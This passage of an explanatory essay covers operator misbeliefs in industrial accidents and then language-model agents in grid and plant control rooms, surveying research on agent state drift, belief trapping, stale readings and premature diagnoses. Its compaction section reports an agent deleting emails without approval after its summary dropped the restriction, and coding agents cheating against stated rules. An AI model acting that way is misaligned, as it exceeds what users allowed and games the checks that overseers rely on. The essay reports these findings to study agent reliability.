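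In this case the unsafe control action was FirstEnergy's failure to cut off some customers around Cleveland. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reported the joint US-Canadian task force's finding that doing so could have prevented the blackout. The task force put the necessary cut at about 1,500 megawatts. Just before 16:06 another major line shut off, and within minutes about 50 million people in the two countries had lost power. BTW Media's account of the official chronology says the grid was still within its limits shortly before the first of the three lines failed. The operators therefore had about an hour in which a correct picture of the grid would have been enough for them to prevent the blackout.

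FirstEnergy's operators held a false belief because feedback never reached them. A stuck gauge still shows a number that someone can compare with other readings, but an alarm list that has stopped updating looks the same as one with no new alarms.

### The pipeline at Marshall, Michigan, 2010

At 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, Enbridge's control centre in Edmonton, Canada, was completing a planned shutdown of Line 6B, an oil pipeline 30 inches (76 cm) across, when the pipe burst in a wetland at Marshall. The instruments worked and alarms sounded at once, but the operators had another explanation for the alarms.

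The staff attributed them to column separation. When the pressure in a pipeline falls too low, some of the oil can turn to vapour and leave a gap in the liquid. Like a leak, this gap produces low pressure and a mismatch between the oil entering and leaving the line. The explanation was plausible because a shutdown lowers the pressure even without a leak. Enbridge left the line idle for about ten hours, as planned, according to a notice from the federal pipeline regulator, PHMSA (2012). A new shift came on duty during that time.

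Operators normally fix column separation by pumping in more oil until the gap closes. The new shift restarted the line at about 4 a.m. and pumped for an hour, but the pressure did not recover. They stopped, discussed it, and tried again shortly after 7 a.m. A manager suggested that the computer or the instruments might be at fault, and said that if the pipe had ruptured, "someone is going to notice that and smell it" (24/7 Wall St., *Michigan Oil Spill Compounded by Poor Safety Procedures*, 2012). People in Marshall had called the police about a smell the evening before, but nobody had told Enbridge. Canada's National Energy Board recorded that the control centre learned of the rupture from an outside telephone call at 11:17 a.m. By then, more than 17 hours had passed since the pipe ruptured.

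The US National Transportation Safety Board estimated the spill at 843,444 gallons (3.2 million litres). Its accident summary, *Marshall, Michigan* (2012), calculated that Enbridge had pumped 81% of this into the line during the two restarts. The operators took low pressure as a reason to add oil, so, as at the feed tank, a false belief led to a command that made the situation worse.

The operators had the wrong picture because they misread correct feedback. More accurate pressure sensors would probably not have helped, since the operators already had accurate signs of a leak and had explained them away.

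### Milford Haven and Buncefield

Two British accidents involved simpler errors about equipment. On the morning of 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and operators shut down every unit but one. In that unit, a low-level alarm led several valves to close. When the level recovered, one valve stayed shut although the control room showed it as open, according to a Belgian government summary, Direction risques chimiques' *Explosion et incendies Raffinerie Texaco*. For hours, liquid backed up behind the valve and overfilled several vessels. The operators kept the unit running and tried to treat the symptoms one at a time. The unit then exploded, injuring 26 people.

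In *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive criticised control-room screens that gave no overview of the process. An overview could have shown the operators that liquid was entering one part of the unit and not leaving it.

The accident at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, closely resembled the hypothetical case of the stuck transmitter at the feed tank. Petrol began flowing into Tank 912 on the evening of 10 December 2005. At 3:05 the next morning the level gauge stuck, showing the tank about two-thirds full. Petrol kept flowing in and began to overflow at about 5:37. A large vapour cloud formed and exploded just after 6 a.m.

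Like the feed tank, Tank 912 had an independent high-level switch meant to stop the filling automatically, but it did not work either, according to the official report, *Buncefield* (Competent Authority Strategic Management Group). The ordinary level alarms stayed silent because they took their readings from the stuck gauge. That gauge had failed 14 times in the previous three months, according to *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident* (Elliott, 2016). Staff trusted it so little that they sometimes timed the filling with alarm clocks, as the European Commission's Joint Research Centre noted, but they could not infer from its general unreliability that it had stuck that night.

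### What recurs

At Three Mile Island and Milford Haven, the control room displayed commands as though the equipment had carried them out. Such a display is correct as long as the equipment works, so operators learn to trust it. It is wrong when the equipment fails, which is when operators most need accurate information. Because the command seems to have worked, they have no reason to repeat it.

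The operators in several of these accidents also had an innocent explanation for the warnings that had usually been right before. The drain pipe at Three Mile Island did run hot, earlier startups at Texas City had produced high pressure, and column separation does occur in pipelines. Trusting a familiar explanation is reasonable, but repeated alarms may not reveal when it is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that column separation causes 99 of every 100 alarms of a certain kind and a leak causes one. If either cause would keep triggering the alarm while it persists, the odds stay at 99 to 1 in favour of column separation, however many times the alarm sounds.

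The operator needs an observation that would differ between column separation and a leak. Pumping restores the pressure in most cases of column separation but not in a burst pipe. Suppose it fails to do so in one separation out of 100 and in every leak. If the odds favored separation by 99 to 1 at the start, then after an hour of pumping without result they are 99 × 0.01 to 1, or about even, and continuing to pump is far too risky. Enbridge had a rule for this purpose that limited operators to ten minutes of pumping under a condition they could not explain, but they exceeded the limit because they thought they could explain the condition.

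Operators had too many alarms in some incidents and too few in others. At Three Mile Island more than 100 went off in the early stages. Operators could not suppress the unimportant ones, and the printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind. Craig Faust, an operator, told the commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." At Milford Haven the two operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, about one every two and a half seconds. In Ohio and at Buncefield, the alarms that mattered never sounded.

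At shift changes, operators tended to pass on a conclusion without the evidence for it. The night crew at Texas City wrote a single line about the tower in their log, leaving out its level and which valves were closed. At Enbridge, operators kept the diagnosis of "column separation" through three shifts. The incoming staff had not seen the pressure drop when the pipe burst, so they were less able than their colleagues to question the diagnosis.

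A handover can also help correct a wrong picture. Frederick once testified that the crew closed the backup valve at Three Mile Island at the suggestion of a supervisor arriving for the next shift, who had not spent two hours believing that the system was too full. But he said on another occasion that they closed it because they could think of nothing else to try.

### Toledo, 2022: a test with modern displays

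Most of these control rooms are now decades old. Screens and alarm systems have improved since then, but the fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, on 20 September 2022 suggests that the improvements have solved only part of the problem.

The trouble began the day before, when water built up in a drum in one of the crude oil units and liquid overflowed into other equipment. As operators moved naphtha, a flammable liquid, out of the way, some of it reached a drum that normally holds only fuel gas. That drum began to fill at about 6:09 p.m. and overflowed into pipes leading to boilers and furnaces. At about 6:32, workers began draining naphtha from the drum directly onto the ground. The vapour ignited at 6:46, killing two employees, who were brothers. Insurance Journal (2024) reported property damage of about $597 million.

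In the 12 hours before the fire at the BP-Husky Toledo refinery, the control room received 3,712 alarms, an average of one every 12 seconds, according to The Chemical Engineer's *CSB releases final report on fatal bp-Husky Toledo refinery explosion*. The CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) lists the alarm flood as one of four main safety issues, and the board found that it had delayed responses to critical alarms. A computerised control system makes new alarms easy to add, so modern equipment can make a flood worse.

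The other patterns are harder to find at Toledo. The workers knew the drum contained liquid because they were draining it, and the CSB's main findings do not describe a single wrong diagnosis like column separation. The refinery's hazard studies had identified overflow as a risk, but the safeguards did not prevent it. Chemistry World reports that BP had investigated a related incident in the same part of the refinery in 2019 and failed to introduce new safety measures. The case is good evidence that operators still lose track of a plant when there are too many alarms, but weaker evidence that they still hold one false belief for hours.

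### Does a story about false beliefs blame the operators?

An account of what operators wrongly believed can easily become a list of things they should have noticed. A reader who knows that the valve was open struggles to imagine how an operator could attribute a pipe temperature of 285°F to leftover heat. Critics also say such accounts stop too early, because if the operator's error explains the accident, nobody has to ask who cut the staff, put off the repairs or ignored the last warning.

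BP's investigation of the Texas City explosion found that staff had failed to follow procedures and called this one of the critical factors, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005). By then the company had dismissed several employees. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), in its 2007 announcement, blamed "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels" of BP. One operator had been running the controls for three process units, and some workers had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days without a day off. The level gauge, a level alarm and a control valve were already faulty before the startup, which the CSB concluded should not have begun.

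Leveson accepts the criticism of hindsight but thinks investigators should still consider what people believed. She tells investigators to assume that people meant well and to reconstruct what each person knew at each decision until the decision makes sense. Words such as "should have" suggest that the investigator has stopped too soon.

Leveson's example is a tank at a chemical plant that overflowed and injured several workers. The official report said the available evidence should have clearly shown the control-room operator that the tank was filling. In Leveson's account of that evidence, almost everything the operator could see suggested that it was not. The panel showed the inlet valve as closed because it displayed only the command sent to the valve, not its actual position. The flow meter read zero, and a colleague at the tank had looked and seen no flow. An alarm that should have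 sounded at 7.5 feet had failed. When a higher-level alarm did sound, the operator assumed it was false, because it went off about once a month for routine reasons, and turned to a serious alarm elsewhere in the plant.

The investigators had pointed out that the operator could have called up a graph of past readings. In response, Leveson uses the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's distinction between data that exist somewhere in the system and data that a busy person would have a reason to look at. The report recommended reminding operators of their duty to respond to alarms, whereas Leveson's analysis supports adding a sensor that shows the valve's true position, which would also help future operators.

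In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The plant had the same kind of valve as Three Mile Island and a reactor from the same manufacturer. As at Three Mile Island, the operators saw the pressuriser level rise and cut back the emergency water. They closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was at only 9% power, so nothing serious happened. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in writing that the same mistake at full power could damage the core. The President's Commission found that no plant received new instructions in the 13 months before the Three Mile Island accident.

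Enbridge also had a precedent. In March 1991, operators at its Edmonton control centre interpreted alarms from a ruptured line in Minnesota as column separation and faulty instruments, and pumped oil into the line for more than an hour. The company adopted its ten-minute rule as a result, according to an NTSB passage quoted by The Tyee (2012). Different people reached the same false belief from similar signals years apart, which suggests that the signals, training and procedures were much more to blame than anyone's carelessness.

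The objection still has some force, because a false belief explains only part of what went wrong. At Texas City it explains why the tower overflowed, but not why the relief valves discharged into a drum that vented to the open air. The CSB found that a flare, which burns off escaping fuel, would have prevented the accident or greatly reduced its severity. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* reports that cost had discouraged the refinery from installing one. Leveson's method can account for such decisions because it treats managers as controllers and includes their beliefs about the risk, but an investigator who examines only the control room will miss them. NERC, which set reliability standards for the North American grid, makes a similar point about Ohio in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004). It rejects explanations such as "the alarm processor failed"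 and traces the blackout to decisions by people and organisations, including the failure to keep trees away from the lines.

Investigators can recover a gauge reading from a recorder, but they learn what an operator believed mostly from testimony given weeks or months later. Such testimony can be uncertain, as Frederick's two accounts of the backup valve show. Accident reports also come from cases that ended badly, so they cannot show how often operators form a wrong picture of a plant and correct it in time.

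## What do language model agents do in plants and grids today?

As of late 2026, the language model agents in real control rooms mostly read documents, alarms and requests, and leave the decision to a person. The best-documented ones in daily use help California's grid operator review requests to take equipment out of service. Refineries and chemical plants are trying out software that can also act on its own, but the language model in it mostly drafts procedures in advance or puts another program's findings into words.

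### Outage review in California

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) balances supply and demand for about 80% of the state and oversees grid reliability across much of the western United States. Owners who want to switch off a power line or generator, for instance to repair it, send an outage request, and staff check whether the rest of the grid can cope. Mistakes in these records matter. Before the 2003 blackout, a line outage missing from the data threw off MISO's state estimator.

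Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* is the fullest public account of the agents. It reports on a 2026 conference panel at which CAISO's Gopakumar Gopinathan presented the system. Khuhro is a senior vice-president at OATI, the software company that built the agents with CAISO. CAISO receives more than 500 new outage requests for generators and 200 for transmission equipment every day, and about 3,000 outages are active at any time. Staff spend around 40 hours in total reviewing a day's outages, or about three and a half minutes per request.

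A workflow agent reviews the next day's outage requests every night. It checks how each outage fits the grid model and affects the market, compares it with past outages, searches the text for keywords, and writes a report that flags anomalies. An advisor agent answers questions about operating procedures and historical data, with citations. A "recon" agent monitors critical outages and raises an alert if changing conditions threaten reliability. Other agents combine these jobs and start when an event or a coordinating program triggers them.

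Latitude Media reported during the 2025 pilot that one agent read the free-form notes attached to requests and interpreted them with CAISO's own dictionary of operational terms. Another matched new requests to old ones by equipment, location and procedure. OATI had met with more than 200 CAISO staff beforehand, and operators tested four agents one at a time before OATI combined them.

According to Khuhro, the system now analyses more than 500 requests in under eight minutes each night. The agents only prepare the review. CAISO's reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the decision, so the system does not replace the 40 hours of staff time.

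CAISO's public statements are more reserved. At the start of the pilot, Khaled Abdul-Rahman, its chief information and technology officer, told the American Public Power Association that freeing up time "can make a real difference for our operators". Latitude Media quoted a senior adviser at CAISO as saying, "I don't want to overhype it." In its review of 2026, CAISO lists "artificial intelligence readiness" among its investments, which sounds more like preparation than a finished change.

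The published figures also measure only speed. Khuhro doesn't report how often the agents miss a dangerous combination of outages or flag a harmless one. When someone asked the panel how to test for missed events, the answer was to compare the agents with classical methods and to keep people in the loop as a second line of defence. Human review can catch missed events only if people still check what the agents have passed. If a nightly report flags 20 requests out of 500, a busy reviewer has little reason to open the other 480.

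### Alarm assistants and laboratory systems

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) has built an alarm assistant called aLLarMa. An operator types a question in plain English, such as which alarms are "chattering" (switching on and off repeatedly), and gets a table, a diagram of the connected equipment and an explanation written by a language model. EPRI keeps the operational data separate from the model and says this design eliminates hallucinations (EPRI, 2026). The assistant can run on a utility's own server or a laptop. So far it is a public demonstration site, and the early version covers a single substation.

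Keeping the data separate should make it harder for the model to invent an alarm. It would not have helped FirstEnergy's operators in 2003, when their alarm software stopped without warning, because an assistant that searches an alarm list can find only the alarms that reached the list. The assistant began as a way to search alarms, but the 2026 version also offers "basic suggested actions".

*eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (since renamed the National Laboratory of the Rockies), proposes a more ambitious design. The assistant would read the operating procedures, suggest actions, simulate them on a digital twin of the grid and recommend the best one. A human operator would make the final decision, because eGridGPT has no legal accountability and cannot carry out its own suggestions.

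Grid companies keep one model of the network for real-time operation and another for planning, and the two may use different names for the same equipment. In the first, narrow test of eGridGPT, a small language model matched the names. The researchers then simulated one grid event with the converted model and compared it with a simulation based on the state estimator's data. The power flows on a major route and the frequency agreed closely. The test provides useful evidence about this tedious clerical job, but little about whether eGridGPT would give good advice in an emergency.

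By June 2026 the laboratory had an alarm dashboard, SEA-IT, running on its own hardware. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) lists the obstacles to wider use: confidentiality agreements restrict access to the data a model would need for training, extreme events may be unlike anything in the training data, and the grid obeys physical laws whereas a model's output is probabilistic.

At the panel Khuhro describes, Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) warned that agents working in real time need guaranteed fresh, good-quality data, because stale data could lead to hallucinations, invalid answers and potentially cascading failures. This is an engineering judgement, and Khuhro's account cites no case of stale data causing these problems. But it plausibly could, since even an accurate level reading from the feed tank would be a metre too low after half an hour.

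PNNL's own published demonstration avoids the problem by using past events. In *GridCoPilot for Thermal Events*, Chaturvedi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had a language model translate questions about heatwaves and cold spells into database queries. It got all 64 right, across two kinds of question, both kinds of weather and 16 regions. The researchers caution that its performance on more varied wording needs further study.

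Chinese grid companies use AI closer to live operations, though still mostly for advice. On 30 July 2025, a few hours after Typhoon Co-may made landfall, a dispatcher at State Grid's company in Jiaxing handled a tripping fault with help from Qihang, a decision aid that China Daily (2025) calls a "virtual chief dispatcher". Gao Hongchao, a scientist on a national virtual power plant project, says in Eco-Business' *How far can AI improve China's power grid?* that a grid that puts reliability first cannot make full use of AI for dispatch, and that AI mostly assists decisions. The agent that China Southern Power Grid (2026) showed at a conference in Shanghai is less involved in live operations. It wrote a planning report for a distribution network in ten minutes.

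### Refineries and chemical plants

The boldest claims come from the chemical industry. In January 2026 Borouge, a plastics producer in Abu Dhabi, announced that it had completed a proof of concept for "AI-powered autonomous operations" in live production at its Ruwais complex with Honeywell, a US maker of control systems. In June, Honeywell launched the product, Experion Cognition, saying it "brings autonomous control rooms into production" (Honeywell, 2026).

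Borouge describes the trial more cautiously, as progress toward an AI-driven control room. It says the results indicate the potential to raise efficiency by up to 20%, cut downtime by 20% and lower operating costs by up to 15%. It plans to demonstrate this potential further and look at where else to use the technology. Neither company specifies in its announcement which commands the software issued during the trial, how long it ran or how often an operator overruled it. The announcements are therefore good evidence that Borouge let the software work on live production at a large plant, but they give little indication of how much control it had.

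The oil company TotalEnergies is piloting a related Honeywell assistant at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. On a unit that turns heavy residue into lighter products and coke, the assistant forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes before an alarm, according to Honeywell (2025). The refinery's general manager, Raphael Duflos, said only that the company believed the assistant "could contribute to safer operations". Seven months later, Honeywell reported a warning time of five to ten minutes across several pilots.

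If the feed tank had an alarm at 7 m, a warning twelve minutes earlier would come at 6.6 m, leaving plenty of time to cut the inflow. But Honeywell doesn't report how many forecasts were false. Dozens of false forecasts would add to the kind of alarm flood that operators faced at Toledo.

Other companies are using or testing parts of the same system. Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) reports that Chevron has deployed the system's guidance on responding to alarms, and that ADNOC Gas tested agents for faulty sensors and unusual process behaviour in late 2025. Emerson, a Honeywell competitor, offers power and water plants agents that run in the background and act only with human approval. These accounts come from the vendors and don't give error rates either.

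### Which part is the language model?

Vendors use the word "agent" for different kinds of software. In Control Global's *Honeywell offers virtual angels for your shoulder* (2025), the agents behind Honeywell's assistant include small language models, model-predictive control and reinforcement learning. A model-predictive controller calculates its next moves from a numerical model of the process, and plants have used such controllers for decades. A reinforcement-learning controller learns by trial and error which moves give the best results. Neither needs to process language, so a plant can have a highly autonomous "AI agent" with no language model in the control loop.

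Experion Cognition has a sensor malfunction agent that looks for readings that have frozen or drifted while staying within their normal limits. Another agent uses machine learning on historical data to find abnormal patterns, and a third follows fixed rules. The language model is used before runtime to turn the plant's written procedures into automated work instructions, or to interview an engineer if no written procedure exists. The plant's experts check each instruction before operators can use it. Colin Hams, who manages the product, told Control Global that "we're not generating this on the fly at runtime", because AI can be flawed and hallucinate.

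Other products divide the work similarly. In an earlier Honeywell system, one AI model identified possible responses to a problem and a language model put them into plain words, according to Control Global's *Digital Cognition fuels collaboration at Honeywell*. ControlRooms, a Texas company that launched troubleshooting agents for chemical plants in September 2026, detects anomalies with models trained on thousands of process variables.

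This arrangement greatly reduces the risk of drift inside the language model, because the model doesn't keep a running estimate of the plant's state. The model can still introduce a mistake into another controller. Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user's elbow* describes an engineer asking the assistant to design the controls for a fourth boiler based on those for the third. If the new boiler is smaller, a figure copied from the old one could cause control errors for years. The agent at the feed tank made the same kind of mistake when it used the area of the larger tank next door. Here, though, engineers can read the design before the boiler is lit.

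### The highest authority so far

Experion Cognition has the most authority of the systems in these plants. It can guide an operator through a response or "autonomously execute approved actions", according to Control Global's *Experion updates advance modular upgrades, AI operations and cybersecurity* (2026). For example, it can replace a drifting sensor's value with a calculated one. It normally runs at level 3 of the Purdue model but can run at level 2. By default, Honeywell's control system has no access to the safety controllers.

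When software replaces a sensor value, the substitute becomes feedback for every operator and controller that uses it. At the feed tank, replacing the stuck 4.0 m reading with a level calculated from the two flow meters would stop the drift. If the software wrongly rejected a healthy transmitter and one of the flow meters was inaccurate, the same action would start a drift, and the operator would see the wrong level too.

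A language model may have drafted the procedure that the software follows, but it doesn't choose the action at that moment. Two other examples come closer to giving it that choice. At Honeywell's 2025 demonstration, a user could tell the assistant to reduce a feed rate if a certain temperature was reached, and the assistant asked for confirmation. *AI helps boost energy sector's smart shift* (2026), a promotional article from China's trade promotion council, CCPIT, describes a plant manager in China who told an energy management system, WHES OS, to put production first and charge the batteries while power was cheap. The system generated a complete schedule within seconds. The article calls it an "autonomous decision-maker", but its actual authority depends on whether a person approves the schedule before the batteries follow it.

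| Authority | Language model systems | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering questions | CAISO's advisor agent | Daily use |
| | GridCoPilot | Demonstration on past events |
| Summarising alarms or requests | CAISO's nightly reports and outage alerts | Daily use; reviewers decide |
| | aLLarMa, SEA-IT | Demonstration and laboratory tool |
| Recommending actions | aLLarMa's suggested actions | Demonstration |
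| | eGridGPT | Research design; cannot act |
| Changing setpoints | Honeywell's feed-rate request | Demonstration; user confirms |
| | WHES OS battery schedule | One plant, in a promotional account |
| Switching equipment | None documented | |

In well-documented cases, language models therefore do no more than advise. Researchers have proposed going further. *Large language model-based power dispatch agent* (2026), a paper part-funded by Guangdong Power Grid Company, proposes a framework for an agent that would dispatch power, and several groups have let agents run simulated plants. Hams expects plants to move toward autonomy in steps, but says process control is "in the very earliest stages of adopting artificial intelligence".

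No public report up to early December 2026 appears to trace an accident, a blackout or a near miss to a language model agent in a control room. That is only mildly reassuring, since few such agents are in use and nearly all leave the decision to a person. When an operator follows an agent's bad advice, the operator still issues the command, so an investigator may record it as human error unless the plant has kept the advice. New York auditors who examined how utilities use AI were already concerned about "growing dependency", according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

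## How does an agent's picture of the plant go wrong?

An agent's picture of a plant can go wrong even when the correct information is in its input. In recent experiments, agents relied on old values after newer ones had arrived, dropped rules when they summarised their own work, and settled on diagnoses that their own evidence contradicted. Most of these experiments used text tasks such as shopping, coding or finding faults in cloud software. They are good evidence that agents can fail in these ways, but they don't show how often each failure would occur in a plant.

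### Where the process model resides

A thermostat keeps its temperature reading in one known place. A language model agent's process model comes from four places:

- The model's weights, the numbers that training produced, hold general knowledge, such as the fact that a tank fills when more liquid enters than leaves.
- The context window, the text that the model can take in at one step, holds its instructions, recent readings and messages.
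- Notes or memory files hold facts that software saves and puts back into the context window later.
- Fresh queries bring in current data, such as a new reading from the level transmitter.

The weights normally stay fixed while the agent works, so whatever it learns about this particular tank has to reach it as text.

Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey of agent errors, describe an agent as keeping a "belief state". After each step it updates this belief from the previous one, its memory, its last action and the new observation. The ideal version is a probability for every possible state *s* of the plant, given the history *h* of everything the agent has done and seen up to time *t*:

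*b*ₜ(*s*) = P(*s*ₜ = *s* | *h*ₜ)

A controller with this belief could discard its history, because the belief contains everything from the history that matters for the next decision. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) argues that typical agents don't maintain such a belief. They run a language model over a growing text log of past actions and observations, and the model has to work out the present state again at every step. At the feed tank, that log might contain a level of 4.0 m from 9:00, a level of 6.5 m from 10:15, and everything the agent wrote in between while assuming the tank was half full.

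### State drift: the new value is there, but the agent uses the old one

*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) named this failure state drift. It occurs when the current fact is in the agent's context but the agent acts on a stale or incomplete version of it. For example, an agent shows state drift if it has both readings and sets the inflow for a level of 4.0 m. State drift is only one cause of process model drift, and it doesn't cover an agent misled by a stuck transmitter, because the true level never reached that agent's context.

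The researchers used questions about long chat histories and put every relevant conversation into the prompt to separate state drift from failures to find a fact. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 36 of 306 questions wrong. Two other models judged the failures, and both classed 16 of them (44%) as state drift, about 5% of all the questions. In one case, a user mentioned a 1-gallon fish tank once, in passing, and later talked about a 5-gallon tank and, at length, a 20-gallon one. When the user asked how many tanks there were, including the one for a friend's child, the model answered two.

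On a benchmark of longer agent tasks, state drift accounted for 63.5% of the failures in shopping, 38.5% in searching and 19.0% in travel planning. These are shares of failures, not of attempts, and they depend on a judge's opinion. In the chat-history test, the DeepSeek judge labelled 63.9% of the failures as drift and the judge from another family, GPT-4o, labelled 55.6%. They gave the same verdict in 69.4% of cases, but judges who labelled at random with those frequencies would agree in

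0.639 × 0.556 + 0.361 × 0.444 = 0.516

or about 52% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (0.694 − 0.516) / (1 − 0.516) = 0.37

That agreement is weak. Two passes by the same DeepSeek judge reached 0.67. The judges agreed barely better than chance on why the agent had used the wrong value. Two people also labelled 12 failures, half of which the judges had disagreed on. One person labelled 8% of the 12 as drift and the other 25%, compared with the judge's 50%, so Fan and colleagues treat the judges' rates as upper limits.

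They then built 234 conversations, each with a trap, so that they could compute both the right answer and the answer a reader who had lost track would give. Given the whole transcript, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 15% of the questions correctly and gave the trap answer 64% of the time. GPT-5.4-Nano did best among the models that worked from the full transcript, with 28% correct. The researchers designed the traps to catch models and tested only small or inexpensive ones, so these figures are weak evidence of how a leading model would do in ordinary work.

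In one of the traps, a speaker states a figure calculated from other figures, one of those figures then changes, and the model repeats the old result. In a plant, suppose the agent has noted that the feed tank will overflow in two hours, and the outflow then drops from 40 to 30 m³/h. The level now rises by 3 m an hour, so a tank at 4.0 m overflows in 80 minutes. The agent could have the new outflow in its log and still plan for an overflow in two hours.

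### Belief trapping: many steps and no progress

An agent that notices something is wrong may still fail to find out what. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) uses the term "belief trapping" for an agent that keeps acting without meaningful progress towards its goal. The agent may repeat a useless action, repeat a cycle of actions, or collect irrelevant information. The term describes stalled behaviour, and a trapped agent's beliefs may all be true.

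Their software detects trapping from the last eight steps with a health score:

health = 1 − *P* × max(*S*, *R*)

*P* is the share of open issues that stayed open throughout, *S* is the share of steps without progress, and *R* measures how often the agent's picture returned to an earlier one. A health score of 0.25 or less counts as trapped. Suppose the feed-tank agent investigates why the level isn't rising although more liquid is entering than leaving, and it queries the same stuck transmitter eight times. The question stays open and no step helps answer it, so *P* and *S* are both 1 and the health score is 0.

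Luo and colleagues ran three models, Qwen3.7-Plus, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, on four benchmarks. In the one most like plant work, the agent must diagnose 103 faults in cloud software from measurements, logs and alerts. The detector found trapping in 74% of the runs with Kimi-K3 and 53% with GLM-5.3, although Kimi-K3 ended up slightly more accurate. Agents working from the plain log named the faulty component in 69% to 73% of cases, but got both the component and the type of fault right in only 24% to 37%. An agent with the same weakness in a plant might trace a problem to the feed valve without discovering whether the valve had jammed or received the wrong signal.

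The trapping rates depend on thresholds the researchers chose. The detector would also miss the most dangerous kind of drift. If an agent is aiming to hold the tank at 4.0 m and the stuck transmitter reads 4.0 m, the agent has no open issue. The formula then sets *P* to 0 and gives a perfect health score of 1 while the tank fills.

### Readings that age between queries

A reading can be correct when it arrives and wrong when the agent uses it. If the level changes at a known rate, the longest time that a reading stays usable is

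maximum age = tolerable error / rate of change

The level in the feed tank rises 2 m an hour, so a reading stays within the tolerable error of 0.25 m for 7.5 minutes. If the agent raises the inflow to 80 m³/h, the level rises twice as fast and a reading stays within that error for less than four minutes, which is shorter than the five minutes between the agent's decisions. The agent needs to query the tank's cross-section only once, because it doesn't change.

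*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can tell such cases apart. Each test conversation contained a tool result, such as a database lookup, followed by a short, medium or long gap and then a question. People judged whether the agent should query the tool again or answer from the result it had, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear verdict. Each model's score was the average of the share of needed queries it made and the share of needless queries it avoided, so a model that always queries or never queries scores 50%.

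The best of 18 models scored just over 55% without timestamps, and none exceeded 65% with a timestamp on every message. Most models responded to the timestamps by querying more often, including when nothing could have changed. The Qwen3 models' written reasoning included an actual timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases.

This weakness is well measured, but in models that are now old, such as OpenAI's o3. Further training on such examples greatly improved the smaller models that the researchers tried it on. A plant also doesn't have to rely on the model to catch old readings, because ordinary software can block any reading older than a set limit.

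### Summaries that drop a qualification

When the log approaches the limit of the context window, the software usually prompts the model to summarise its work and continue from the summary, a step called compaction. If each decision at the feed tank added 1,000 tokens (word fragments) to the log, compaction would happen about every 13 hours with a limit of 160,000 tokens, and about every three and a half days with a limit of a million.

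Suppose an operator tells the agent to build up stock but keep the inflow below 50 m³/h until someone has checked the high-level switch. A summary that says only "build up stock" is accurate but omits the important part, the temporary limit on inflow.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what can happen when a summary omits a restriction. An agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b was asked to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, when told only to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had lost the restriction. Repeating the restriction after compaction cut the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13, so the agent sometimes broke the restriction even when it was present. In a wider test, the summarising methods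 kept 17% of such restrictions on average, while storing the restrictions separately from the summary preserved more than 90%.

Stronger models drop fewer rules from their summaries, but the losses accumulate over repeated compactions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents three rules against cheating and checked whether each summary kept them. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. Across the models, summaries lacked about 0.9 rules after the first compaction and 1.9 by the tenth, because each summary drew on the one before it. The agents that cheated had begun before the first compaction, so the experiment doesn't show that losing the rules caused the cheating.

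In real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of the users' requirements about what to build, but 37% of their instructions about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without knowing a restriction, though it may then do the task incorrectly. Summaries are likely to lose warnings about a doubtful sensor for the same reason, since the agent can keep controlling the tank without them, but neither team tested this.

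### An early diagnosis that absorbs later evidence

Suppose the inflow valve jams open and the level rises faster than the agent expected. The agent concludes that the transmitter is reading high. It then takes each higher reading as further proof that the transmitter is bad, much as Enbridge's operators took low pressure as a sign of column separation. The two flow meters could show whether the transmitter is wrong.

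*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) defines premature commitment as settling on an interpretation so early that it prevents useful revision. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), on faults in cloud systems, gives the example of a model that immediately attributes a fault to high memory usage and never considers the network or the disk, despite relevant alerts.

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) provides the best measurements. Agents ran experiments to find a hidden fault, and 24.1% of the 6,596 experiments could distinguish the true fault from a rival explanation, compared with 19.2% if they had chosen at random. The agents still came across distinguishing evidence in nearly every session and typically ran 16 more experiments after first seeing it, but they often failed to use it in their diagnosis. One agent tested a suspected cause in three ways, obtained evidence against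 it, and still named it as the cause 14 experiments later.

Marozzo and Liò (2026) warn in *LLM-as-an-Investigator* that extra reasoning or interaction does not necessarily prevent an agent from committing to a wrong hypothesis. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing software faults in autonomous heavy vehicles that tries to keep the first theory from spreading among its agents. Several agents receive a neutral description of the symptoms, and only one sees the theory in the original fault report and must look for evidence for and against it. The design is sensible, but the argument for it rests on how anchoring works, not on a measured reduction in errors.

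### A command assumed to have worked

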